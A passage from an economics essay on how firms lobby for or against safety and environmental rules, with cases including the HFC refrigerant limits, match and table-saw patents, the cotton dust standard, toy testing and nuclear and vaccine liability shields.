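Some defenders of the 2023 deadlines owned no substitute. PHCC (2026), an association of plumbing, heating and cooling contractors, sued together with associations of distributors and air-conditioning contractors. The AIM Act keeps reducing the supply of HFCs whatever the EPA does about supermarkets, and in 2026 the Supreme Court left in place a ruling in favor of the EPA's program (Kurt, *SCOTUS Declines to Hear Refrigerant Case Seeking to Curb EPA Power*). If supermarkets keep buying systems that need HFCs, less will be left for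 everyone else. The contractors cited the EPA's own forecast that the delay would raise refrigerant prices by 12 to 24 percent by 2029. They also supported the part of the rollback that let them install old air conditioners they had in stock.

Each group's inventory explains its position more easily than its views on the climate do. The contractors may still be right about prices. The EPA's savings figure fully counts only the lower purchase price of older equipment, and according to Chemnick it leaves out the cost to manufacturers that had prepared for the change.

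The environmental group NRDC also sued to restore the stricter deadlines. *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer* (McKenna, 2026) reports that Alta Refrigeration, the manufacturer the administration had praised, sued because the rollback did not go far enough.

### A patent given up

DuPont faced several large competitors that could develop their own substitutes. A safety rule is more awkward when a single company holds the patent on the substitute, because the rule then looks like a favor to that company. This appearance of favoritism nearly stopped the campaign against white phosphorus matches.

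White phosphorus made matches that would strike anywhere, but its fumes gave factory workers "phossy jaw," a disease that rots the jawbone. Several European countries agreed in 1906 to ban it. In the United States, John Andrews of the American Association for Labor Legislation investigated nearly all the match factories in 1909 and documented more than a hundred cases of the disease. A harmless replacement, phosphorus sesquisulfide, already existed, but it cost somewhat more, so a company that adopted it alone would have been at a disadvantage.

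The American constitution made a ban difficult. States regulated factory safety, and a state that acted alone would have driven its match factories elsewhere and still been unable to keep out matches made in neighboring states. Most lawyers thought Congress had no power to ban a manufacturing process, but the Supreme Court had upheld a heavy federal tax on colored margarine in 1904. The reformers copied the idea and proposed a tax on white phosphorus matches so high that nobody would make them.

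The Diamond Match Company, the largest producer, owned the American patent on the sesquisulfide match. Its support for the bill made opponents suspicious, because a tax on white phosphorus matches would have left competitors dependent on Diamond for the safe alternative. Diamond offered them licenses, but the suspicion remained. In January 1911, after President Taft had publicly asked it to, the company gave up the patent so that anyone could use the process. Congress passed the tax in April 1912, at two cents per hundred matches. White phosphorus matches disappeared from the American market, and factory workers stopped getting phossy jaw.

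Diamond gave up less than it might seem, because the patent dated from 1898 and had under five years left. As the largest producer, the company could also expect to do well if everyone had to use the costlier material. Still, it acted more than a year before the vote, with no guarantee that the law would pass.

### A patent kept

In 1999 Stephen Gass, a patent attorney with a doctorate in physics, invented a brake for table saws. The blade carries a small electrical signal that changes when skin touches it. A spring then drives an aluminum block into the teeth and stops the blade within about five milliseconds, so a user who might have lost a finger gets a small cut. Table saws send around 30,000 Americans a year to emergency rooms, and several thousand of them lose a finger or part of one.

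Gass offered licenses to the big tool companies, but none took one. In 2003 he and his partners asked the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission to make such a system mandatory. The next year their company, SawStop, began selling its own saws.

The rule that the commission eventually proposed allowed any device that limited the depth of the cut to 3.5 millimeters in a standard test, and did not mention SawStop's brake. But SawStop had around a hundred patents, and when Bosch started selling a saw that saved fingers by a different mechanism, SawStop sued. In 2017 a federal trade agency barred Bosch from importing the saw. After that, competitors had a good argument that the rule would effectively give SawStop a monopoly. They also objected to the price, since a basic table saw cost about $200 and SawStop's cheapest model cost several times as much.

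In February 2024 SawStop told the commission that it would release one important patent to the public once a mandatory rule took effect. Its competitors replied that it would still hold its other patents. The commission had estimated in 2023 that the rule would produce net benefits of more than $1 billion a year, mostly by preventing injuries, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

The commission withdrew the rule after President Trump had removed its three Democratic members, and it was dropping other proposals too, so the patents may not have decided the outcome. But two decades of dispute over monopoly had helped delay a decision until a commission hostile to new rules was in office.

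### When a patent is worth more than the rule

A patent makes a safety rule more valuable to the patent's owner and less acceptable to everyone else. Whether the owner should keep the patent depends on how much it reduces the rule's chances of passing. Suppose the owner's profits are as follows.

| | Company keeps the patent | Company gives it up |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | $10 million | $8 million |
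| Safety rule | $40 million | $20 million |

If the rule has a 10 percent chance of passing while the company holds the patent, the company can expect 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 10 = $13 million. If it gives up the patent and the rule then passes with probability b, it can expect 20b + 8(1 − b) million dollars, which is more than $13 million when b is above 42 percent. An offer like SawStop's, which takes effect only if the rule does, is safer because the company keeps the $10 million if the rule fails. That offer is worth making when b is above 30 percent.

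A conditional offer may not raise b by as much, because competitors have to trust that the release will cover everything they need. SawStop's record of enforcing its patents gave them little reason to trust this, whereas Diamond's competitors had no such doubts by the time of the vote. The match was also a simpler product than the saw brake. One patent covered the match's essential ingredient, while patents might protect a saw brake's sensor, trigger, braking mechanism or housing.

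Rules on refrigerants have mostly avoided this problem. The supermarket limits set a maximum global warming potential, which both Solstice's products and carbon dioxide can meet, and nobody needs a patent license to use carbon dioxide. So a patent holder can lobby for such a rule without being its only beneficiary. A standard leaves room for competitors only if they can meet it in practice. The saw rule also left the method open, but Bosch's experience suggested that SawStop's patents might cover the alternatives.

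In 1990, governments met in London to turn the Montreal Protocol's limits on CFCs into a complete phaseout. Developing countries threatened to stay out of the treaty because a few companies in rich countries would control the substitutes. The rich countries refused to force companies to license their technology, which suited DuPont. They promised to make access to the technology easier and set up a fund to help developing countries pay for the change.

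## Do safety and environmental rules favor large established firms?

Patents and substitutes give a few companies a special reason to want a rule, but size is a more common advantage. If a large firm can spread the fixed costs of compliance over more sales, most safety rules should help it against smaller competitors, regardless of who asked for them. Economists have tested this idea in many industries, and one of their sharpest disagreements is about American textile mills.

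### Cotton dust

Workers who breathe raw cotton dust can develop byssinosis, or brown lung, a disabling disease. In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limited the dust to 200 micrograms per cubic meter of air where mills spin yarn and 750 where they weave cloth.

Dan River, Milliken and Cone Mills, all large companies, each challenged the rule in a federal appeals court, which upheld it for textile mills in 1979. The manufacturers' trade association and 12 of its members then took the case to the US Supreme Court, in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Marshall*, and lost in June 1981. Their lawyer, Robert Bork, called the standard "extraordinarily severe and costly." Justice Stevens asked him whether the rule would be "feasible," as the law required, if a quarter of the firms closed and the rest expanded to make the same amount of cloth. Bork declined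 to propose a test for feasibility. The surviving firms might well profit in that situation, yet companies with a good chance of surviving were among those trying to stop the rule.

Two teams of economists tried to find out whether investors expected the rule to help or hurt the mills. Both used an event study, a method that infers a rule's effect on profits from share prices around the dates of news about it. The researcher estimates how a share normally moves with the market and attributes the rest of its movement to the news:

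abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Here a and b come from the share's past returns. Suppose a is zero and b is 1.2, so the share usually rises 1.2 percent when the market rises 1 percent. If it rises 5 percent in a month when the market rises 2 percent, the abnormal return is 2.6 percent.

*A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation* (Maloney and McCormick, 1982) found positive abnormal returns, which suggests that the OSHA cotton dust standard made textile firms more valuable. But *The Economic Consequences of the OSHA Cotton Dust Standards* (Hughes, Magat and Ricks, 1986) estimated that the standard reduced the market value of cotton firms by about 23 percent.

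The studies differed mainly in how much time they covered. According to *Economic Consequences of OSHA Cotton Dust Regulation* (Feroz, Haag and Raab, 1995), Maloney and McCormick treated 1980, the year the standard took effect, as a single event and used the monthly returns of 14 firms over twelve months. Many other things can affect an industry in a year, and this method attributes all of their effects to the rule. Cotton firms and synthetic-fiber firms both gained. The synthetic-fiber firms might have gained because cotton had become more expensive, but a good year for textiles would have produced the same result. Investors had also known about the rule since 1978, so share prices may already have reflected its cost.

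Hughes and colleagues used daily returns around 17 events in the rule's history. No single event had a clear effect on share prices. A 23 percent loss spread evenly over 17 events would be less than 1.5 percent each, which a share can easily gain or lose on an ordinary day. Across all the events, the estimated loss was somewhere between insignificant and the full cost that OSHA had forecast. Larger cotton firms did no better than smaller ones. Daily returns can miss the effect of news that leaks out gradually, but they are much less likely to include the effects of unrelated events.

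Freedman and Stagliano (1991), in *Differences in Social‐Cost Disclosures*, also found that cotton textile shares fell in response to the Supreme Court's decision. On balance, the share prices suggest that investors expected a loss of uncertain size. They may have expected it because imports kept American mills from passing much of their costs on to customers. Foreign mills did not have to obey OSHA and could sell more cloth in the United States if prices rose.

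### What happened to the mills afterwards

Share prices reflect what investors expect, and expectations about the cost of this rule were too high. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), a study for Congress, compared OSHA's forecast of $280.3 million a year with an estimated actual cost of $82.8 million. OSHA had mostly assumed that mills would add ventilation and enclosures to their old machines. Many instead bought new machines that worked faster and gave off less dust. Foreign competition was already pushing mills to modernize, so the rule was probably not responsible for all of the productivity gains that followed.

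By the mid-1980s the large mills had changed their position. Viscusi (1984), in *Cotton dust regulation*, observed that they now seemed to have a vested interest in keeping the standard unchanged. They had already paid to comply, like the refrigerator makers who defended limits on HFCs. Viscusi thought that the rule had improved workers' health at a much lower cost than expected, but that it still cost far more than its benefits were worth, and that cheaper ways to achieve similar results were available.

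Feroz and colleagues measured how efficiently textile and clothing companies turned their assets and spending into revenue between 1974 and 1991. Efficiency improved after 1980, and more for large companies than for small ones, but the researchers concede that their data do not permit a valid statistical test of the difference. The number of small textile companies in their database fell from 81 to 46, or 43 percent, while the number of large ones fell from 21 to 16, or 24 percent. The numbers of small and large clothing companies fell at about the same rate. Not all of these companies failed, since companies can also leave such a database by merging or changing their main business.

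OSHA's review of the rule, *Occupational Exposure to Cotton Dust* (2000), found the opposite trend among very small businesses. The number of cotton textile workplaces with fewer than 20 employees rose by 21 percent between 1977 and 1992. Both findings can be true because Feroz and colleagues used a database that mostly covers publicly traded companies, and a "small" one may employ hundreds of people. Perhaps mid-sized firms had the hardest time.

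OSHA estimates that the share of cotton textile workers with byssinosis fell from 12 percent just before the rule to 0.68 percent afterward, or from about 12,000 people to 700. Everyone who commented on the review, including employers and trade associations, wanted to keep the standard.

### Where size or age was an advantage

The cotton dust studies concern one rule. Bartel and Thomas (1985), in *Predation through Regulation*, looked at workplace safety and pollution rules across American manufacturing from 1974 to 1978. They tested whether some firms gain because such rules raise their rivals' costs. Their equation for profits, in simplified form, was:

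profits = c + R × (a₁ + a₂S + a₃U + a₄F) + other factors

R is the burden of regulation on an industry, S is the average number of workers per plant, U is the percentage of workers with union contracts, and F is the percentage of workers in the Northeast and Midwest. Complying costs money, so a₁, the coefficient on R, should be negative. If large, unionized or northern firms gain an advantage over their competitors, the other three coefficients should be positive. Bartel and Thomas used a similar equation for wages, because unions might capture some of the gains.

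All three advantages clearly changed how regulation affected wages. The estimated effect was −12.39 + 0.0345S + 0.0917U + 0.1526F, where S is the number of workers per plant, U measures unionization and F measures location. Only the sign of the effect matters here. In an industry with average unionization and location, it is negative below about 52 workers per plant and positive above that.

The results for profits give less support to the idea that large firms gain. Plant size helped only weakly, and the benefit stopped growing at around 205 workers per plant. With average unionization and location, the estimated effect on profits was negative at every plant size that Bartel and Thomas report. The effect was positive for the most heavily unionized industries and for those most concentrated in the North. So industries with larger plants lost less than those with smaller ones, but these results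 don't show that the rules made large firms' owners better off.

Bartel and Thomas suspected that their profit data were poor and gave more weight to the wage results. Their data also covered industries rather than individual firms, so if wages rose in an industry with large plants, we cannot tell from the data whether the large firms gained at the expense of the small ones. They used OSHA's fines to approximate the cost of complying with its rules, but a firm that spends heavily on safety may never pay a fine.

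Bartel and Thomas cite a 1982 study by George Neumann and Jon Nelson, which found that enforcement of the 1969 coal mine safety law drove small mines out of business. They also cite Peter Pashigian's 1984 article on pollution rules and plant size, which found that large plants could comply at a lower cost per unit than small ones. That gives an industry a reason to build fewer, larger plants.

A rule can also favor existing firms by making it more expensive for new ones to enter the industry. Stephen Ryan, in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry* (2012), studied American cement makers after Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990. Cement is expensive to transport, so a plant has few competitors, and a new one nearby can greatly affect its prices. Ryan built a model in which firms decide whether to enter, expand or leave, and estimated it from the industry's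 behavior before and after the law. He found that the law had greatly increased the cost of entry, most of which a firm could not recover if it later left. Based on compliance costs alone, existing firms would appear to have lost money, but they gained when Ryan also accounted for the competitors kept out. Cement buyers and producers together lost between $810 million and $3.2 billion, not counting any benefit from cleaner air.

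The broadest evidence that regulation favors large firms comes from Singla's *Regulatory Costs and Market Power* (2023). Singla used machine learning to extract compliance costs from the documents that federal agencies published with major rules, including those on safety and pollution, between 1970 and 2018. Singla then compared small and large firms in the same industry, state and year. When an industry's compliance costs doubled, employment rose by 1.4 percent at large firms and fell by 1.5 percent at small ones. The profit rates of the largest tenth of firms rose by 1.2 percentage points.

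Something else, such as new technology, might have been helping large firms at the same time, so Singla repeated the test on rules that agencies had proposed but never finalized. These had no effect on concentration, which is good evidence that the rules themselves mattered. But Singla's estimates rely on agencies' cost forecasts, which are written before anyone has complied. OSHA's forecast for its cotton dust rule was more than three times the actual cost, and if errors like this are common, they would distort Singla's results. This matters most for Singla's boldest claim, that the growth of regulation explains 31 to 37 percent of the rise in market power.

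Customers can also strengthen large firms when they react cautiously to a rule. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018 and made websites answerable for how they and their suppliers handled personal data. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside vendors that more than 27,000 websites used for advertising, visitor statistics and similar services. One week after the law took effect, websites had cut their use of vendors by 15 percent. They were more likely to keep the big ones, especially those owned by Google and Facebook, and concentration among vendors rose by 17 percent. An article carried by ABC 17 News presents the 17 percent as proof that the law immediately consolidated the market, but the figure describes only the initial effect, which had faded overall by the end of 2018. The increase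 lasted only among advertising vendors, which regulators were examining most closely.

### The firms in the middle

In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) found that the smallest firms do not bear the heaviest compliance burden relative to their size, as they would if compliance costs were mostly fixed. They scored 19,636 job tasks by how closely each is related to regulation, and combined the scores with data on the jobs and wages at about 1.2 million American workplaces to calculate the share of each firm's wage bill that went to compliance between 2002 and 2014. The average was 1.34 percent on their strictest definition and 3.33 percent on their broadest, which includes dealing with taxes.

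Firms with around 500 employees spent the largest share of their wages on compliance, and the smallest firms spent the smallest share. The mid-sized firms' share was 47 percent higher than that of the smallest firms and 18 percent higher than that of the largest. For example, if a firm of 500 spent 1.47 percent of its wages on compliance, the smallest firms would spend 1 percent and the largest about 1.25 percent.

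Trebbi and colleagues think the hump arises because small firms are exempt from many rules, while large firms can give compliance work to specialists and spread the cost. In a hypothetical example, one rule costs $4,000 a year and applies to firms with at least 20 employees, a second costs $40,000 and applies from 100 employees, and a third costs $400,000 and applies from 500.

| Employees | Rules that apply | Total cost | Cost per employee |
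|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | $0 | $0 |
| 20 | one | $4,000 | $200 |
| 100 | two | $44,000 | $440 |
| 500 | all three | $444,000 | $888 |
| 5,000 | all three | $444,000 | $89 |

Real costs also have a part that grows with the workforce, so they do not fall this steeply for the largest firms.

Uneven enforcement could produce a hump too, if inspectors ignored small firms. But Bartel and Thomas found that in the 1970s OSHA inspected small firms more intensively per worker than large ones, although this difference had nearly disappeared by 1978. Trebbi and colleagues looked for an effect of uneven enforcement in their more recent data and found no evidence of one.

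Trebbi and colleagues' results seem to contradict Singla's, but the two studies measure different costs. Singla, who calculates that regulation costs a small firm $9,093 per employee and a large one $5,246, counts the costs that federal agencies predicted for major rules, including machinery. Trebbi and colleagues count the people firms actually employ to deal with rules of every kind. Their measure leaves out the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up a compliance system, which may stop a new firm from starting. It also leaves out payments to outside lawyers and accountants. These make up under 10 percent of compliance costs in industry surveys, but a firm with ten employees probably relies on outsiders more than the average firm does. The true burden on very small firms is therefore probably somewhat heavier than Trebbi and colleagues estimate.

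Data on environmental spending support the view that small businesses often face a lighter regulatory burden. Randy Becker, Carl Pasurka and Ronald Shadbegian (2013) used a government survey of manufacturers' spending on pollution control and found that larger plants and larger firms tended to spend more relative to their output. This doesn't necessarily contradict Pashigian's finding that large plants comply more cheaply, because regulators may demand less of small plants.

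An exemption therefore spares the smallest firms the cost of compliance, but these firms rarely threaten a market leader. The firms that do are often medium-sized and have just outgrown the exemption. Legislators who want to protect competition, including those who write size limits into AI bills, have to consider at what point in its growth a firm will lose the exemption.

### Testing toys

In 2007 Mattel, the largest American toy company, recalled millions of toys, some because of lead paint and others because of small magnets that children could swallow. Congress responded in 2008 with the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act, which set strict limits on lead and required manufacturers to have children's products tested by outside laboratories.

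A laboratory charges for each design it tests, however many copies the company sells. Suppose the tests cost $2,000. A company that sells 200,000 copies of a toy pays one cent per copy, while a woodworker who sells 200 pays $10. Small makers complained about fees of thousands of dollars for a single toy, and many made dozens of designs. Some used only unpainted wood, which had never been the problem. The German wooden toy maker Selecta stopped selling in the United States.

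The law also let a manufacturer use its own laboratory if the Consumer Product Safety Commission was satisfied that the company could not influence the results. Mattel applied, and in 2009 the commission approved several of its laboratories. Mattel, whose recalls had helped to provoke the law, could now do its own testing. Few competitors were large enough to run a laboratory that would qualify, so most had to pay an outside one, even if they had recalled nothing.

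The commission postponed many of the testing requirements in early 2009, and Congress changed the law in August 2011, three years after passing it. A company with no more than $1 million in annual revenue can now skip some of the outside tests for any product it makes in quantities of 7,500 or fewer. It must still obey the limits on lead and pay for an outside test of its paint. The exemption does not help a company with $5 million in revenue and no laboratory.

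Toys became safer during these years. The commission recorded 172 toy recalls in fiscal year 2008 and 34 in 2011, and recalls over lead fell from 19 to 4. The testing rule accounts for only part of this improvement, because retailers and manufacturers had good reason to be more careful after the scandals of 2007, whatever the law required. The limit on lead probably produced most of the benefit to children's health. Congress could have paired that limit with any of several testing systems, and its choice among them determined which companies gained.

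Mattel clearly wanted permission to use its own laboratories. That doesn't show that it wanted the testing requirement, which it could have done without.

### Do the firms that gain also lobby?

Most of these studies measure only how firms fared after a rule took effect. Bartel and Thomas titled their article *Predation through Regulation* but had no data on what any company had asked for. The cement and data protection studies don't show that the firms that benefited had sought the laws, and the cotton mills fought the rule that applied to them for years.

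Two studies look at what firms asked for. Singla collected the comments that companies sent to agencies about proposed rules and used software to classify each comment as supportive or opposed. Large firms opposed regulation on average, but they pushed for rules that would hurt small firms. They seem to have known which rules would help them and to have been willing to bear some cost to get them.

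The economists Macedoni and Weinberger analyzed more than 20,000 federal lobbying reports from companies. Companies must disclose what they lobbied about but not which side they took, so Macedoni and Weinberger classified a sample by hand and trained an algorithm to classify the rest. The algorithm was right 86 to 87 percent of the time. They found that a firm at the 75th percentile of sales was 12 percentage points more likely to support a restrictive rule than a firm at the 25th. The gap was widest in concentrated industries and in those where compliance costs are mostly fixed, such as toys and drugs.

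This evidence is correlational, and large firms might support rules for other reasons, such as to influence the details, advertise their quality or look responsible. To check for these, Macedoni and Weinberger controlled for firms' spending on lobbying and research and their social responsibility scores, and the link with size remained. But these measures are rough. For example, you can't tell from a company's total lobbying spending whether it backed a particular bill to hurt its competitors or to get a clause changed.

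They also found that, among firms of similar size, those with more money invested in plant and equipment were more likely to oppose regulation, presumably because they would have to rebuild. This may help explain the response of the cotton mills, which were large but full of old machinery when OSHA wrote its rule. Once they had replaced the machines, they had little to gain from repeal.

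## Why have industries accepted regulation along with protection from lawsuits?

A large toy company can spread the cost of a laboratory over millions of toys, but no electric utility in the 1950s was large enough to pay for an accident that contaminated a city. Insurers would cover only part of that risk. A firm in this position may care more about limiting its liability than about avoiding regulation.

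Suppose a plant earns $50 million a year and has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that does $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is only $1 million a year, which the owner could easily afford. But a single accident would ruin the company, and its lenders know this. If a law caps the owner's liability in return for licensing, inspections and a levy that together cost $5 million a year, the owner may well accept, even though this is five times the expected damage.

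### Four kinds of liability shield

A cap on damages limits the total a firm can owe. A no-fault fund, usually financed by a levy on the industry, pays injured people without requiring proof that anyone was careless, and in return restricts their right to sue. Under a government indemnity, taxpayers cover some or all of the firm's liability. A compliance defense protects a firm that followed federal rules, and some AI bills have included one for developers.

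These differ mainly in who bears the loss. Suppose an accident causes $10 billion of harm and the company responsible can pay $2 billion, including insurance, before going bankrupt.

| Shield | Company pays | Others pay | Victims' uncompensated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2 billion | nothing | $8 billion |
| Cap of $1 billion | $1 billion | nothing | $9 billion |
| No-fault fund of $6 billion | its share of the levy | $6 billion, from the whole industry | $4 billion |
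| Government indemnity above $1 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion, from taxpayers | nothing |
| Compliance defense, rules followed | nothing | nothing | $10 billion |

Even without a shield, victims don't receive most of the money they are owed, and they get the $2 billion only if they win in court. A cap on liability therefore costs them less than it seems to, and a cap combined with a compensation fund can leave them better off. A compliance defense by itself gives victims nothing, so the public has to rely on the rules being good enough to prevent the accident.

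### What the reactor companies told Congress

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors under federal licenses, but did not protect them from claims for damages. General Electric wanted to sell reactors, but Francis McCune, one of its vice-presidents, had already warned that the damages from an accident might exceed "the corporate assets of any given contractor or insurance company."

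The industry disagreed at first about how urgent the insurance problem was. In 1955, the president of Consolidated Edison, Hudson Searing, told Congress that the lack of insurance would not delay his company's planned reactor, though it might deter smaller companies (Mazuzan and Walker 1984, *Controlling the Atom*). When the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) asked companies later that year, General Electric wanted a law promptly, while Westinghouse and several utilities were willing to wait. Congressman Chet Holifield said that companies that had campaigned for private nuclear power were "suddenly becoming a little coy."

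By May 1956 insurers had organized three pools that could together offer each plant $60–65 million of cover. No American industry had been able to buy more than $15 million before, but the new cover was still much less than a bad accident might cost. The AEC estimated that the worst accident at a plant the size of the Dresden station, which General Electric was building in Illinois, could cause up to $900 million of property damage. A 1957 study for the AEC put the worst case at about $7 billion and 3,400 deaths. The few experts who would guess at the odds of a major release put them between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion per reactor per year.

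The companies' position hardened as a bill became likely. In March 1956 Searing said Consolidated Edison would build its reactor but would not load the fuel until the insurance problem was solved. A year later McCune told Congress that General Electric would stop work on Dresden if the bill failed again, and that all its civilian nuclear contracts allowed it to stop work.

A company asking for protection has a reason to exaggerate its need, and some evidence suggests that these companies did. After Congress failed to pass the bill in July 1956, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told his colleagues that industry representatives had assured him the delay would not hold up their reactors. Strauss later explained that the companies were still investing because they were confident the bill would pass at the next session. Both statements can be true. A company loses little by refusing to fuel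 a reactor that is years from completion, and the threat would have been tested only if Congress had kept failing to pass the bill.

The hearings make it fairly believable that the companies would not have run large reactors without any protection, but they are much weaker evidence of how much protection the companies needed. The AEC wanted an unlimited indemnity because it thought any ceiling would be arbitrary. The congressional committee chose $500 million, which its staff director had suggested because it was halfway between zero and a billion.

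The Price-Anderson Act became law in September 1957. It required operators of large reactors to buy all the private insurance available, committed the government to pay up to $500 million more, and capped total liability at $560 million.

### Who gave something up in 1957?

Senator Clinton Anderson attached three licensing requirements to the bill. A committee of safety experts would review every power reactor, its reports would be public, and the AEC would hold a hearing on every application. McCune, the insurance pools and an association of electrical manufacturers all wrote in support of these requirements, so the industry probably didn't accept them only to get protection from lawsuits. Presumably they thought some public reassurance was worth a few months' delay.

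The opposition came from the regulator, the AEC, which complained that hearings would slow licensing and that experts would be less candid in public. It accepted the rules because it wanted the indemnity.

Congress later asked more of the companies. *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act* (Brown, 2021), written for a group of nuclear contractors, reports that a 1966 amendment made the companies waive their main legal defenses after a severe accident, so a victim would only have to show that the accident caused the injury. In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's money with payments from the industry.

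### How the nuclear cover works now

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes the current system, which has two layers. The operator of each site buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all 95 large reactors in the country pay equal shares of the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. A 5 percent surcharge can raise that limit to $165.9 million.

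500 million + (95 × 165.9 million) ≈ $16.3 billion

The industry owes nothing beyond that amount. Congress would have to decide whether to pay the remaining victims, and the law does not specify where the money would come from. Victims might also have to wait. Owners have to pay at most $24.7 million per reactor per year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years.

No accident has used up the first layer. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the worst American accident so far, led to payments of about $71 million in today's money. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The liability limit for a similar American accident, with releases from three reactors at one site, would be $47.8 billion.

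In 1957, supporters expected the young industry to need this help for about ten years. Congress has extended the act repeatedly, most recently in 2024, when it allowed the government to keep extending coverage to new reactors until the end of 2065. Once covered, a reactor stays covered for as long as it operates.

### How large is the subsidy?

The industry has argued that it receives no subsidy, since its customers pay for the insurance the law requires. Anthony Heyes, writing in *Regulation* (2002), replied that the subsidy is the additional coverage that companies do not have to buy. Companies benefit from this even if they never have an accident, just as a driver benefits when someone else pays for their car insurance.

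The value of the cap to an operator is roughly the chance of an accident that exceeds it, multiplied by the average excess. Under today's $16.3 billion cap, a $100 billion accident would leave $83.7 billion uncovered. If the chance of such an accident is 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, the cap is worth about $8.4 million a year for each reactor. If the chance is 1 in a million, the cap is worth about $84,000, and nobody knows which estimate is closer to the truth.

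Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, tried to get around this by using insurers' premiums. They fitted a curve for the probability of losses of every size, based on the premiums for the first $160 million of cover and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's estimate of the probability of a worst-case loss. From this curve, they estimated that expected losses above the liability cap were $60 million per reactor per year before 1982, and $22 million after Congress raised the cap to about $7 billion in 1988.

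In a comment on that article, Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) pointed out that its estimate rested on a misreading of the insurance contracts and overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten. Correcting this would reduce the later figure to between $2.2 million and $5.5 million.

Four years later Heyes rejected both estimates, including his own. The method assumes that insurers know the true odds of an accident and set premiums accordingly, and he thought none did. His new guess was 0.5 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is hard to reconcile with either estimate. A large reactor generates about 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so even the higher estimate, $22 million, comes to less than 0.3 cents per kilowatt-hour.

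### Does a cap make companies less careful?

Holifield, the only member of the committee to dissent in 1957, warned that the act would let companies take undue risks with public safety. He noted that "hardheaded insurance companies" had refused to cover the full danger. An operator who will not pay for the worst outcomes has less reason to spend money preventing them, a problem economists call moral hazard.

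A federal court in North Carolina accepted this argument and struck down the cap. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Duke Power Company v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc.* (1978). It reasoned that the cap did not weaken the licensing process and that the utility would probably suffer the largest loss in an accident. The Three Mile Island accident a year later fitted the second point, since the cleanup was expected to cost about $1 billion, many times what the public received in compensation. But the point fails for the accidents that matter most, such as Fukushima, where the damage outside the plant was enormous.

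Heyes accepted that an operator has plenty to lose even when its liability is capped, but he thought the act makes safety depend more on regulators, because operators have less liability to fear. How much this matters depends on how good the regulators are, and Heyes was skeptical of them.

*Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) models one such decision, when reactor owners would install the new control-room displays and other emergency systems that the regulator ordered after Three Mile Island without a common deadline. With each owner's maximum payment into the industry pool set at $5 million, an average owner in the model installed the systems 3.81 years after the order. Raising the maximum to $65 million shortened the wait only to 3.58 years. Adding a 30 percent discount for owners who had installed the systems shortened it to 1.65 years.

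The larger payment does so little because every owner pays the same amount wherever the accident happens. With a hundred reactors, making your own plant safer removes only about a hundredth of the risk you are paying for. These are results from a model with assumed costs and probabilities, so the exact waiting times don't mean much. The logic still applies to the present pool, which charges the careful and the careless equally. (Private premiums do vary with a plant's safety record, but they are small.)

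The Department of Energy's contractors have even better protection, because the department pays their liability in full. In the 1980s some members of Congress wanted to let the department recover the money from its contractors, but Congress settled for fines and criminal penalties for breaking safety rules. In 2005 it also rejected a proposal to let the department recover money after intentional misconduct.

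### The whooping cough vaccine

Vaccine makers asked for protection after the lawsuits had started, whereas nuclear companies had asked before anyone sued them over a power reactor. In the early 1980s, American babies received DTP, a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough). It contained whole killed pertussis bacteria and often caused fever. Some doctors believed it also caused permanent brain damage in rare cases, and a British study in 1981 estimated the risk at about 1 in 310,000 injections.

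Later research gave little support to this belief. In 2006 Australian researchers tested 14 patients with brain damage that doctors had attributed to the vaccine, and found that 11 had a mutation linked to severe epilepsy. Jurors in the 1980s did not have this evidence, and a 1982 television documentary had alarmed many parents.

Families filed nine suits against makers of the DTP vaccine between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market. When the third, Lederle, had production problems in 1984, federal officials asked doctors to postpone booster shots so that there would be enough vaccine for babies. Lederle estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. A dose had cost well under a dollar at the start of the 1980s. In 1986 Lederle charged $11.40 and said that $8 of it was for lawsuits.

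Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, under which the government began paying claims in 1988. A family that believes a vaccine injured a child must first file a claim against the government, generally within three years of the first symptoms. A specialist judge, called a special master, hears the claim without a jury. The government keeps a table that lists injuries for each vaccine and how soon after vaccination they must appear. If the child's injury is on the table and appeared in time, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government shows another cause. Otherwise, the family must prove that the vaccine caused the injury.

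Successful claimants are compensated for medical costs and lost earnings, and receive up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. The program also pays their lawyers' reasonable fees, often even when a claim fails. The money comes from a levy on each dose, now 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents, or $2.25 for a DTP shot. The program has paid out more than $5 billion.

A family can reject the result and sue the manufacturer, but the act makes such a suit difficult. The manufacturer is not liable for unavoidable side effects if it made the vaccine properly and gave adequate warnings, and courts usually presume that warnings are adequate if they meet federal requirements. In return, manufacturers must keep detailed records of every batch, and both they and doctors must report certain injuries.

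### What happened to the bargain

In 1992, six-month-old Hannah Bruesewitz had seizures after a DTP shot and was left with lasting disabilities. Her parents filed a claim in April 1995, one month after the government removed her condition from the injury table. They therefore had to prove that the vaccine caused it, and they failed. They then sued Wyeth, which had taken over responsibility for the vaccine, arguing that it should have sold a safer design.

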